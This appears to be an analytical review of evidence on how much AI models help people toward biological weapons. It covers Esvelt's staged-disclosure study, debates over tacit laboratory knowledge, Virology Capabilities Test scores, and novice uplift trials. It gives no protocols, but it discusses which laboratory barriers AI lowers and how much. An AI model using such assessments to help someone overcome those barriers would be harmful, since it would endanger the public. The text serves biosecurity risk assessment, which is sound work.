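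Comparing average scores gives more statistical power than counting people above a cut-off, because it uses everyone's result, and Marcus criticises cut-offs for this reason. But a small rise in the average can hide a large rise in the number of high scorers, which a cut-off can reveal. Suppose the experts' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, and 4% of them reach 8 without a model. A model that adds 0.88 points to everyone's score would raise that share to about 9%. Two more gains of the same size would raise it to 19% and then 33%, so each equal gain in the average adds more people above the cut-off than the last. Since Marcus is most worried about the rare expert who succeeds, he has reason to care about a gain that looks mild on average.

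### Esvelt's four stages

RAND and OpenAI tested help with dangers that specialists already knew about. *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (Esvelt, 2025) later tested whether a model could reveal a danger that hardly anyone knew about. Esvelt could test this because he had co-written a technical report, due out in December 2024, on the risks of a hypothetical kind of organism. The models hadn't seen the report in training, and its authors had all doubted at first that the organism could be so dangerous, so the answer would not be obvious even to specialists.

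Twelve people with graduate training in biology, none of whom knew of the report, had an hour to predict what would happen if someone created and released the organism. Ten used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and web search, and two used web search alone. Esvelt himself then questioned Sonnet and a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, while trying not to reveal anything that would earn marks. Copies of Sonnet graded every response against a rubric based on the technical report. For comparison, they also graded a 2010 magazine article on a related idea.

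| Who produced the answer | Tool | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten biologists unaware of the danger | Sonnet and web search | 28.5 (mean) |
| Two biologists unaware of the danger | Web search only | 43.5 (mean) |
| Esvelt | Sonnet | 80 |
| Esvelt | Haiku | 5 |
| Magazine article | None | 36 |

The biologists who used Sonnet did no better than the old article. Sonnet often gave them the false answer that a basic obstacle would stop the organism from growing, and most of them accepted it. Esvelt kept asking the model for examples and telling it to reconsider, whether or not its last answer had been right. With this prompting, Sonnet identified most of the danger. Haiku made a similar mistake and repeated it however often he asked.

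Esvelt proposed four stages on the basis of these results. They are defined by who could learn of a new danger from the model.

| Stage | Who could learn of the danger from the model | Model placed there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody, not even an expert who already knows of it | Haiku |
| 2 | Only an expert who already knows of it | Sonnet |
| 3 | An expert who does not know of it | None in this study |
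| 4 | A person without relevant skills | None in this study |

A stage therefore describes a model and its user together. The same Sonnet model scored from 28.5 to 80 depending on who was asking. At Stage 2 the model can produce the necessary reasoning, but only for someone who hardly needs it, so the uplift is close to zero. A series of trials with ordinary experts could show no uplift at Stages 1 and 2 and a large uplift at Stage 3, even if the model had been improving throughout. Esvelt hoped that testing with someone who already knows the danger would warn developers before models reached Stage 3.

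It isn't clear, though, that knowing the danger made the difference. Esvelt also questioned the model more persistently than the participants did and avoided the tangents that probably distracted them. A biologist who knew nothing of the danger but had learned to ask for examples and second thoughts might have done nearly as well. In that case, Sonnet could move from Stage 2 to Stage 3 because its users got better at questioning it. A third group of biologists, trained to question the model this way, would have helped separate the two explanations. Esvelt says he can't be sure that he gave nothing away in his questions, or that they helped both models equally.

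The comparison between participants is far too small to settle anything. The web-only group had only two people, so a rank-based test could reach significance only if both scored above all ten others or both scored below them. The web-only group's higher average is therefore no evidence that Sonnet made people worse, and the study can't show that it gave them no help.

Haiku's score of 5 and Sonnet's score of 80 look more like a step. Esvelt says Sonnet is clearly more capable than Haiku, and grading noise is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 points. But a model of intermediate size might have scored 40, which would suggest gradual growth, or 5, which would suggest a step. Haiku and Sonnet also belonged to the same series and differed in size, so comparing them provides little evidence of how quickly one generation improves on the last.

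Esvelt writes that capabilities presumably reflect "gradients rather than discrete stages", because users' skill varies continuously and a model doesn't give the same answer every time. He also expects a model's stage to differ from one danger to another, and thinks a new model could skip from the first stage to the third in a single generation. The four stages are therefore most useful as a checklist of who can get dangerous help from a model. Uplift could grow gradually across them, though it could also rise suddenly if a model skipped a stage.

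In his slides for the California legislators two months later, Esvelt described a second case, in which a language model used a biological fact he hadn't known to make a hypothetical weapon much more potent. He called it the first example of Stage 3 he had seen. The report is worrying, but it is his own account of one exchange, with no comparison group. He also supplied the initial idea and the constraints, and few experts would have known what to ask for.

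Repeating the original study on newer models is difficult because the technical report is now public. A later model that gives the right answer may have taken it from the report, and so may the participants. In May 2026, *Can large language models identify novel threats* proposed questioning models of different capability about the same subject, but the purpose is to learn how they decide whether to refuse, not how much they help. A real repetition would need another serious danger that experts have kept private. Some of those experts would also have to test each new model under tight security, and Esvelt expects them to be hard to recruit.

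## Whether hands-on laboratory skill is a sharp barrier

The participants in the trials of 2023 and 2024 wrote plans and answered questions, but none of them had to make anything. The most serious argument for a stepwise rise concerns the hands-on work that these trials left out. Much laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people usually learn by practice or from each other. If a beginner lacks it, better written advice may not help her. Uplift could then stay near zero for years while models improved, and would rise only when a model could supply what written advice leaves out.

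### What held weapons programmes back

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that the success of a biological weapons programme depends on how it organises and manages its work, because that determines how well knowledge spreads among its staff. Other assessments tend to focus on materials, equipment and published science. She based her view partly on interviews with former American and Soviet weapons scientists. Some told her at first that a terrorist could easily do such work, but changed their minds when she asked them to go through it stage by stage.

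The clearest case in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a weapon designed by a Soviet institute. The institute sent detailed protocols and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan, but the plant's staff couldn't make the weapon work. Success took five years. The gaps in the staff's knowledge closed only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the local equipment, conditions and skills then took three more years of testing, and the result differed from the original design.

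She gives two more examples in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union staffed a new facility with leading civilian specialists. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even though experienced weapons scientists trained them. The American programme recruited from the best universities, and its veterans told her they needed about two decades to feel they knew enough about the agents they worked with. Experience with one agent also helped little with another, so a group that failed and switched to a supposedly easier agent had to start again.

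Money did not solve the problem. Righetti, citing her 2014 book, gives estimated spending of $35 billion for the Soviet programme, $700 million for the American one, $80 million for Iraq's and $30 million for South Africa's. In her view, only the Soviet and American programmes succeeded, and only narrowly.

Secrecy made learning harder. Programmes kept their staff apart, so someone who had solved a problem might never meet the colleague who needed the solution. Leaders also preferred loyal people to competent ones, and at one point a dentist ran a South African facility. Ouagrham-Gormley finds the same constraints in small programmes, including the one run by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which failed several times with biological agents before it gave up and made a chemical weapon.

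Of these programmes, the Kazakh plant offers the most useful comparison with one person using a language model today, because its staff had the documents from the start but only later had help from the people who wrote them. A model falls somewhere between the two, since it can answer questions as the visitors could but can't demonstrate at the bench. Having a model as good as the visitors from the first day might have saved the plant about two of the five years. The other three went on local trial and error, which was necessary even with the visitors' help. This is a rough reading of a single case, but it suggests that even with excellent advice the work would still have taken years.

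The state programmes also had to make weapons that met military needs and coordinate hundreds or thousands of people. Someone working alone has no colleagues to keep secrets from, but she also has nobody to make up for the skills she lacks. The podcast's host asked whether a better manager might have succeeded where these programmes failed. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that secrecy pushes leaders to choose loyalty over competence, and that most of the programmes had begun without the right expertise anyway. Both points are reasonable, but because the programmes lacked expertise, openness and good management all at once, their failures don't show which lack was decisive.

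Her evidence explains why uplift might stay low for a long time, but it doesn't show that uplift would then rise suddenly, which a stepwise pattern also requires. She complains that discussion of each new technology jumps from no help to complete help, and says that a contribution of 10% would already be a lot. The barrier she describes is also higher for people with less relevant experience. She expects the learning curve to be much steeper for people with no training than for civilian biologists, and steeper for those biologists than for former weapons scientists.

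### What a model could put into words

The idea of tacit knowledge in science goes back to Michael Polanyi, who argued in the 1960s that science depends on practices and traditions as well as explicit methods. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 essay from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, divides tacit knowledge into weak, somatic and communal kinds.

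Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives an example from laser research. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire quality so good that Western scientists suspected them of making the numbers up. The method involved hanging the sapphire from a greased thread. A Soviet scientist later visited a British laboratory and showed his hosts that his group used oil from human skin instead of animal grease.

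That trick takes one sentence to explain, so a model trained on text that includes it could repeat it. Righetti cites an OpenAI report that models can often answer questions of this kind, which would normally require tracking down a paper's authors. But the British scientists still needed about a year of practice to match the Soviet results. Being told the trick would have kept them from looking in the wrong place, but would not have replaced the practice.

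Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other bodily experience. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that such skills come from hands-on mentorship, not from reading. A text model can describe a movement and suggest exercises, but the user still has to practise. A model that can interpret images can also comment on the result.

Biologists sometimes say that cells look "happy", which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives as an example of knowledge that people can't explain. When the podcast's host asked her about a machine that could judge the health of cells by sight, she doubted that technology could capture such knowledge. That doubt now looks partly mistaken. By 2025, Righetti listed assessing an image of an experiment and working out what had gone wrong among the things models could often do. He expected live advice from a camera to follow. A model can learn from examples to recognise a healthy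 culture, even if nobody can explain how to do it. But users still have to learn the hand movements themselves.

Communal knowledge is spread across a team, and no member has all of it. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, it tends to disappear when the team splits up. A model can't reproduce a laboratory's unrecorded habits. It could replace some of a team's breadth, since it can answer questions from many specialities, though this wouldn't help with physical tasks that need several skilled people. Jia and colleagues think communal knowledge may be a mixture of the other two kinds, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks it is more than the sum of what the members know, and she counts an organisation's culture as a further store of knowledge.

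Local conditions cause trouble even for trained people. She describes a Belgian researcher who learned to perform one difficult step over about a year in a New York laboratory but couldn't repeat it at home, possibly because the water was different. Neither instructions written in New York nor a language model could have told him what was different about his own laboratory. But a model could have suggested checking the water, while a printed protocol would include that suggestion only if its author had thought of the problem.

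Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main objection to relying on models is that beginners can't tell good advice from bad. Esvelt's study provides some evidence for this, since most of the biologists in it accepted a false answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. George Mason University (2024), summarising her views, adds that new tools create problems that require new expertise to solve. For example, a reporter for Transformer with a doctorate in neuroscience couldn't understand the output of a database of protein structures. But a chatbot could at least explain the terms, and a researcher quoted in the same article expects AI agents to start running specialist tools and explaining the results in plain language. Language models may therefore reduce the need for new expertise that earlier tools created.

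The objection also weakens as models make fewer mistakes, because a beginner who can't check the advice has less need to if it is usually right. There is no obvious level of accuracy at which this problem disappears, although a long task can still fail because of one uncorrected error.

### One man's chemistry

In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that citing tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They divide the know-how behind a technical project into "elements of success" and say models can describe these in words.

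Brent and McKelvey's historical example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011 without formal scientific training. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, he learned from online sources, chose between alternative methods and repeatedly worked out why something had failed. His notes were partly a laboratory record and partly a manual for others. Brent and McKelvey consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory work of handling animal viruses.

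The case shows that someone can learn demanding practical chemistry without a teacher, but it is much weaker evidence of how many people could. For biology, Righetti assumes that about one in a thousand people outside the scientifically educated groups could make a virus in a laboratory without AI. If bomb-making were equally hard and a thousand people tried it, the chance of at least one success would be 63%. A single success is therefore compatible with a very high barrier, especially when researchers choose the case because the person succeeded.

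More complex work isn't necessarily harder to repeat, either. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that chemicals are more stable than living organisms, which respond to their surroundings and to handling. A long chemical procedure might therefore be easier to repeat than a shorter biological one. Failure rates for both kinds of work would make the comparison more convincing.

The bomber also had no language model. His success is evidence of what a determined person can do with the internet alone, so it raises the baseline for measuring a model's uplift. A model might have saved him time, but it would probably matter more to someone who would have given up where he kept going.

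In their other test, Brent and McKelvey questioned three models from 2024 and obtained what they judged to be accurate guidance for producing a known virus. This is good evidence that much of the relevant knowledge can be put into words. It doesn't show that a beginner could follow the guidance successfully, which is what the laboratory trial of 2025 tried to find out. Brent and McKelvey also asked the questions themselves, and a beginner may have obtained less. Esvelt, who knew what he was looking for, got far more from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a version of which Brent and McKelvey also tested, than his participants did. Another of their three models was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights are public, so if their assessment is right, nobody can withdraw the guidance it gives.

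Part of the disagreement is about definitions. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* explains that the RAND paper treats knowledge as tacit only if people can't easily articulate it, so a trick no longer counts as tacit once a model explains it. This makes it easy to show that less knowledge was tacit than people had assumed, but it doesn't show how much remains. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley objects to such narrow definitions because they leave out skills that people don't know they have. Her interviews also suggest caution about expert judgements. The veterans had overlooked how much they knew until she made them go through each stage, and an expert reading a model's instructions might fill in missing steps without noticing.

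Brent and McKelvey also criticize existing benchmarks for overlooking how models might help people who are already skilled. This criticism doesn't depend on the dispute over beginners. A trained biologist already has the hands-on skills, so written advice alone might supply what she is missing. A model could therefore help her well before it helped anyone who had never worked in a laboratory.

### Days, months and years

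Jia and colleagues arrange laboratory skills by how long they take to learn, drawing on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience.

| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to different conditions | Months to years |
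| Diagnosing unfamiliar failures | Years |

They argue that treating all these skills as one makes the barrier look higher than it is. They accept that expert judgement takes years to develop and often requires a mentor, but think the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills. As evidence that ordinary people can acquire those skills, they cite the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences American universities awarded in 2022, the 7,500 students who enter the iGEM engineering competition each year, and teenagers who have done successful experiments at home.

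The ordering is plausible, and it explains why Ben Ouagrham-Gormley talks about years while others talk about weeks, since they often have different skills in mind. The examples are weaker evidence about an isolated beginner, because students usually have teachers, working equipment and colleagues who can spot a mistake. Successful home experiments also attract more attention than abandoned ones. The claim that basic skills are enough matters most for assessing risk, and is also the most disputed. Righetti rates the laboratory stages as hard, though he calls the evidence limited and the agreement among his sources only medium.

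The time it takes to learn laboratory skills matters partly because most people give up. Righetti combined terrorist case studies with a survey of experts and forecasters to estimate how long people with violent intentions would persist. Among those who put in at least a month, he estimates that about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six, 8% for a year and 4% for two years. These figures are very uncertain, and his 90% range for two years runs from 1% to 20%.

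Suppose a task takes two years to learn and each new generation of models halves the time. The share of people who persist long enough would go from 4% to 8%, then 16%, then 32%. The gain in percentage points doubles with each generation, as on the steepening curve. An early model that saved a year would have doubled the number of people who learned the task, but a trial could easily miss a gain of 4 percentage points. Righetti draws a related conclusion, that a model would have to help people who would otherwise stop after three to six months to raise the overall success rate much.

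Halving the total time is a strong assumption, though. If basic skills take two months to learn and diagnosing unfamiliar failures takes 22, a model that halves only the first part cuts the total from 24 months to 23, and few additional people would finish. A model that halved the second part would save 11 months. If the task requires diagnosing unfamiliar failures, uplift could stay low until models became good at it, even if they had taught the basics well for years. If Jia and colleagues are right that the simplest route doesn't require that skill, much of the help could come earlier.

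### Several barriers at once

Laboratory skill is one of several barriers. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out that access to information is only an early stage, and that an attacker also needs skills, equipment and materials. They found no empirical study connecting better information from language models with success at the later stages. They therefore recommend analysing the whole chain instead of testing only the information a model can provide.

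Righetti's study attempts something close to this for attacks by individuals or groups of up to five. It identifies three barriers and proposes a test for each that would show when AI had lowered it.

| Barrier | Difficulty now | Proposed capability threshold | Difficulty afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an agent with pandemic potential | Hard | Experts using AI produce a design that most judges on a government-appointed panel consider likely to rival a major pandemic | Medium |
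| Planning and logistics | Medium | In a trial, AI enables science and engineering graduates to write attack plans in two weeks that average 7 out of 9 | Easy |
| Laboratory work | Hard | In a three-month trial, AI adds 10 percentage points to the share of such graduates who make a known virus from start to finish | Medium |

The planning threshold is based on the scale from RAND's exercise, where plans written with a model averaged 3.30. None of the thresholds requires a barrier to disappear, and Righetti expects that finding an agent and doing the laboratory work will still be moderately difficult after AI has passed the tests.

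Many of the experts he interviewed compared the barriers to layers of Swiss cheese, each with holes. They did not believe that any single hard step blocked every attack, or that removing one would make success certain. Removing one layer increases the risk, but by less if the others are strong, and removing several can multiply it. Even with the present barriers, about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials, according to estimates cited by Peppin and colleagues. In Righetti's model, the central estimate is about 89,000 potential lone attackers without AI, with a 90% range from 23,000 to 405,000, and 981,000 with AI past the laboratory and planning thresholds.

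Righetti's estimates of expected deaths also rise in steps, but that is because he calculates the risk only before and after each change, not along the way. The estimate rises from 2,000 a year to 14,000, and then to 50,000 if AI passes the discovery threshold as well as the other two. The second increase is three times as large as the first, but smaller in proportion. His 90% range for the 50,000 figure runs from 3,000 to 984,000, so the size of the steps is also very uncertain.

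Real barriers might weaken over several model generations. Suppose successive models raised the share of graduates who succeed in the laboratory by 2, 5, 9 and 11 percentage points over the control group. Only the last would cross Righetti's threshold. An observer who recorded only whether each model crossed it would see one step, even though the rise was gradual and the third model helped nearly as much as the fourth.

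Help would arrive in steps only if each barrier fell quickly, with long pauses in between. That could happen if one new ability, such as reliably diagnosing problems from images, removed a difficulty that most beginners shared. It is less likely if the laboratory barrier consists of several skills that models become able to teach at different times, because the small steps would overlap. Differences in people's existing skills would make the rise more gradual still.

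If a later stage is the real limit, a laboratory trial could record a large gain from a model's help while the chance of a successful attack barely changed. Aum Shinrikyo made enough of its chemical weapon to kill many people, but it hadn't worked out how to release it effectively, and 14 people died in an attack that might have killed hundreds. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that researchers understand this operational side less well than the laboratory side, which most evaluations test. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley similarly criticises assessments that stop once someone has designed an agent, because agents in the American and Soviet programmes also failed at intermediate stages.

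## Troubleshooting tests across model generations, and what novices gain from them

If beginners fail in the laboratory mainly because they can't work out what went wrong, uplift should rise sharply once models can diagnose the problem for them. Researchers have scored several generations of models on troubleshooting questions, so we can check whether the models acquired this skill suddenly. A February 2026 study also measured how much people with no training in biology gain from using such models.

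### The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025, Jasper Götting and colleagues published the Virology Capabilities Test, 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the team built it. Sixty-eight virologists, with almost six years of research experience on average, submitted more than 500 questions drawn from their own work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them. The team then dropped any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, and left out some material it considered too hazardous.

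In the recommended format, each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. This rule keeps scores low. Someone who flipped a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right 6% of the time and a ten-statement question right 0.1% of the time. Virologists who answered questions matched to their specialities averaged 22.1%.

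The specialists' score is surprisingly low. SecureBio points out that the answer key records what a few virologists agreed on, and that individual experts often disagree with it. It suggests that models do well because their training text contains the opinions of many specialists. In a real laboratory, a researcher who gets stuck asks several colleagues, which the experts taking the test could not do. A model that beats the expert average therefore gives better answers than one specialist working alone, which is easier than matching a good laboratory. SecureBio also found a few questions on which models consistently disagreed with the key. If the key is wrong on some of them, a perfect model would score below 100%.

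### Scores from 2024 to 2026

| Model | Date | Score | Share of experts beaten | Notes on scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | February 2024 | – | more than half | First model to beat the median expert |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | October 2024 | 33.6% | 75% | Original test |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 37.6% | 81% | Original test |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% | 94% | Original test |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% | – | Figure collected by a third party |
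| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% | 100% | Biology filters off, average of at least ten runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% | 100% | Biology filters off, run without OpenAI's Codex software |

The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 comes from TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a web page that tracks scores on the test. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 before its release, and the last row comes from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Refusals can distort comparisons like this one. On a related test about human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions, so its raw score is a poor measure of what it knew. GPT-5.5 refused no questions on the virology test. SecureBio has since published a dashboard of all its scores, which it computes with the same settings for every model.

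The scores rise by about 20 percentage points in the 20 months from October 2024, without an obvious jump. No model scores more than about 6 points above the one in the previous row. The scores rise fastest at the start, by 10 points in the first six months. OpenAI's first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared around the start of that period and may have contributed. But SecureBio doesn't credit them with overtaking the experts, because earlier models had already done so.

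Every score in the table is above the expert average, though, so it can't show whether scores rose steeply before reaching that level.

"Expert level" also covers a wide range. A model first beat the median virologist in February 2024, and by April 2026 two models had beaten every virologist tested. Someone who expects uplift to jump when models reach expert level could place the jump anywhere between those dates. There is also no clear reason for a model's progress to change at 22%, since that figure depends on how well virologists do.

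The expert average may still matter for a student who can ask a virologist, since she would gain little from a model that gives worse advice. But a beginner working alone has only her own guesses and a search engine, so a model could help her well before it matched an expert. Testing whether models beat experts can therefore miss the first help that novices get.

Open-weight models have also passed the expert average. In July 2026, SecureBio cut the test to 279 questions, of which 107 need no image. Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, ran 13 such models on those 107 questions for its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, and Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%, while experts averaged 21.1%. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table, because the questions have changed and the ones with images are missing. On the related test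 about human pathogens, all 13 models scored between 48% and 61%, above the expert reference of 31%. If there is a step at the level of expert troubleshooting, open-weight models are already past it, at least as far as written questions can measure.

### Other tests of biological skill

In May 2025, Justen compared many models in *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks*. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* charts results from several biology tests, largely using his data. In early 2023, models scored below experts on most of these tests, but they quickly overtook the experts and approached the maximum score. On the Virology Capabilities Test, however, scores remained well below the maximum.

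Scores on the other tests may have risen faster partly because of how the questions were written. Varied difficulty among questions smooths a curve, just as varied skill among people does, so steady improvement can look sudden on a test whose questions are all about equally hard. One benchmark's curve is therefore not enough to show whether the underlying skill jumped.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, provides some of the missing evidence from before models overtook experts. The institute, a government body, wrote more than 280 open-ended biology questions, on which people with doctorates scored 38%. In 2022, models scored about 40% lower, or roughly 23%. They first passed the experts at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 the best model scored up to 60% higher than the experts, or roughly 61%. Scores therefore rose about 15 points before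 the crossing and 23 points after it, over periods of broadly similar length, with no sign of a sharp change when models passed the experts.

Models overtook experts on different skills at different times. They passed experts on the institute's written troubleshooting questions in mid-2024, and by late 2025 the best models scored almost 90% higher than experts, whose baseline in biology was 44%. In late 2024, models first wrote protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions) that the institute's graders judged feasible, and the institute confirmed some of these in a laboratory. In mid-2025, models first beat experts at giving advice based on images of the kind a novice might send.

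Advice based on images comes closest to arriving in a step. According to the UK AI Security Institute, models gave far worse advice than a doctoral student would until shortly before that date. But about two thirds of the questions in the original Virology Capabilities Test include an image, and the best scores on that test rose by only about 4 points between April and November 2025. Either the improvement was limited to the simpler images in the institute's test, or it was less sudden than it looked. Even if each skill arrived fairly quickly, the dates are spread over about 18 months, so a person who needs all the skills would have gained help in stages.

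The same report describes a design exercise on a computer in which models learned to find the necessary components in online databases, even without being told which ones to look for, but still struggled to put everything together in the right order. The UK AI Security Institute also cautions that knowledge alone falls far short of the support a doctoral researcher gives in the laboratory.

### Novices with and without models

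*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured what people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments gain from models. "In silico" means on a computer. The study used eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and two groups of participants. Ten people, mostly with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered written questions over two months, each alternating between using models and using only the internet. The second group, 47 people with technical backgrounds, did longer tasks, most of which required programming. Each person in this group typically did one task, either with or without models.

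The participants with models could use several at once, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the trial, Claude Opus 4. They had up to 90 minutes for each question from the virology test and up to 13 hours for the longest task. They could therefore compare answers and return to a problem much more than participants in OpenAI's five-hour sessions with a single model. On most of the benchmarks, the model group's scores kept improving during a task while the internet-only group's barely changed, so a shorter trial would probably have found less uplift.

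Participants with models did better than those with only the internet on seven of the eight benchmarks. Their accuracy on the virology test was 27.7%, compared with 5.1% for the internet-only group. On the related test about human pathogens, the figures were 41.3% and 10.4%. The largest gap was in one of the programming tasks, where average scores were 78% and 17%. Refusals had complicated the trials published in January 2024, but they seem to have mattered little here, since about 90% of the participants with models showed no sign of difficulty with safeguards.

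Zhang and colleagues report 4.16 times higher accuracy overall, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but their adjusted success rates are about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a ratio of about 3.5. The figures agree if 4.16 is a ratio of odds, which is how the paper describes the interval. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 5% success rate has odds of 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying this by 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to a success rate of 18%. Relative uplift is therefore about 3.5, and absolute uplift is about 12 percentage points.

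The UK institute also reports that people without a scientific background who used models had 4.7 times higher odds of writing a feasible protocol than people with only the internet. The size of the uplift also depends on the internet-only group's success rate. With a ratio of 4.7, 34% of model users would succeed if 10% of the internet-only group did, and 82% would if 50% did.

The one benchmark on which models gave no advantage, a long virology exercise, shows how much uplift depends on what the control group has. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the published paper behind the exercise. The internet-only group scored 58%, slightly above the 53% of the group with models. The researchers think having the paper changed the task from finding the right literature to interpreting it. If so, models may help mainly by improving search, but the evidence is a single exercise, and the researchers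 accidentally left out part of its instructions.

Their analysis of participants' written responses points towards error correction instead. The share of responses that corrected a major error was 37 percentage points higher with models (interval 6 to 67). Only 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful help they received, so they may not have noticed how much it mattered. A language model classified the responses, and the interval is wide, but the result gives some support to the idea that beginners gain most from help with troubleshooting.

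### Why people did worse than their tools

On several benchmarks, the models scored higher alone than the novices who were using them.

| Benchmark | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 10.7% |

Participants could probably have doubled their chance of getting a question on the first test right by pasting it into a good model and copying the answer. Zhang and colleagues think many people relied on the models too little. About 83% tried to verify the models' answers, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

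Checking an answer helps only if the person rejects wrong answers more often than right ones, and novices have little basis for telling them apart. Participants with models were right only about 45% of the time even when they said they were 100% confident. The biologists in Esvelt's study also trusted a model too much. How much a user should trust a model depends on how often it is right, so habits learned with one generation may serve her badly with the next.

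Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, is the main exception. Novices with models did much better than the average model alone, and better than the best one, which scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model is especially valuable on open-ended questions. But the participants could also search the web, which might explain the gap instead. Some found questions from this test posted online in full, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on it early.

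A simple calculation shows what the gap could do to the shape of uplift. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability *m*, a person working alone does so with probability *b*, and she uses the model's answer a fraction *a* of the time, whether or not it is right. Her chance of success is

success = *a* × *m* + (1 − *a*) × *b*

On the virology test, *b* was 5.1% and success with models was 27.7%. Using the full-test scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 for *m* gives an *a* of about 0.6 to 0.7. This estimate is rough because the novices answered a sample of 60 questions and used a mixture of models.

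If *a* stays at 0.6, a novice's success would rise gradually with the model's score, though less steeply, at least in answering questions. A model that scored 22%, about the expert average, would raise a novice from 5% to 15%, and one that scored 54%, like GPT-5.6 Sol, would raise her to 34%. The older model would give about a third of the newer one's absolute uplift.

But *a* may change as people learn what models can do. Suppose *b* is 5% and a new model improves suddenly from 10% to 80%, after which models stop improving. If people use the model's answer 20% of the time (*a* = 0.2) both just before and just after the jump, their success rises from 6% to 20%. As they come to trust the model more and *a* rises to 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their success rises to 35%, 50% and 65%. Across a series of trials, their success would rise in an almost straight line, even though the model improved only once.

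Conversely, steady improvement in models can produce a sudden jump in what people achieve with them. Suppose successive generations of models score 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, but people use their answers only 10% of the time until the third generation earns a good reputation, and 90% of the time from then on. Their success rate would be about 9%, 10%, 55% and 64%. SecureBio's virologists may have been close to such a change. Almost all of those it asked expected large productivity gains from a model that could match their test scores, but none were using language models in their work.

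### From answering questions to doing the work

Some critics of results like these argue that a low starting rate makes the ratio look impressive. That is partly true here, because the internet-only group got 5% of virology questions right, which is close to what guessing could achieve on the shortest questions. If a typical question has six statements and people judge each one independently, an overall score of 5.1% corresponds to getting about 61% of individual statements right, and 27.7% corresponds to about 81%. The fivefold gain on whole questions is then a gain of about a third on single statements.

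Novices do gain from models under either measure, though. Zhang and colleagues also gave partial credit on the multiple-selection tests, based on how many changes an answer would need to become correct, and the group with models did better at every stage. Novices with models also beat the expert average on three of the four benchmarks that had one, a comparison that doesn't depend on how badly novices do alone. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90 on the virology test. But the internet-only novices had the same 90 minutes and scored 5%, so time alone doesn't explain the result.

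The small sample is a more serious weakness. Ten participants produced all the results on the six written benchmarks, and some people in the study had experience in testing language models. Testing the same people under both conditions removes many differences between individuals, but it can't show how a wider population would do. The researchers argue that participants had little reason to cheat, because most of those doing written tasks earned an hourly wage with no bonus for good answers. That pay arrangement may also have given them little reason to persist with a hard question when they had no model. A determined person might do better in either group, so it is unclear which way this biases the uplift.

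Zhang and colleagues accept that their tasks were all digital and call the effect in real laboratories an urgent open question. But they also write that people with limited experience can now perform tasks that once took years of training, which is a stronger claim than a study of answers can support. Novices gained much less in the large laboratory trial of 2025. The UK institute's internal studies offer some support for the stronger claim. It reports that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But more persistent people may simply have asked more questions.

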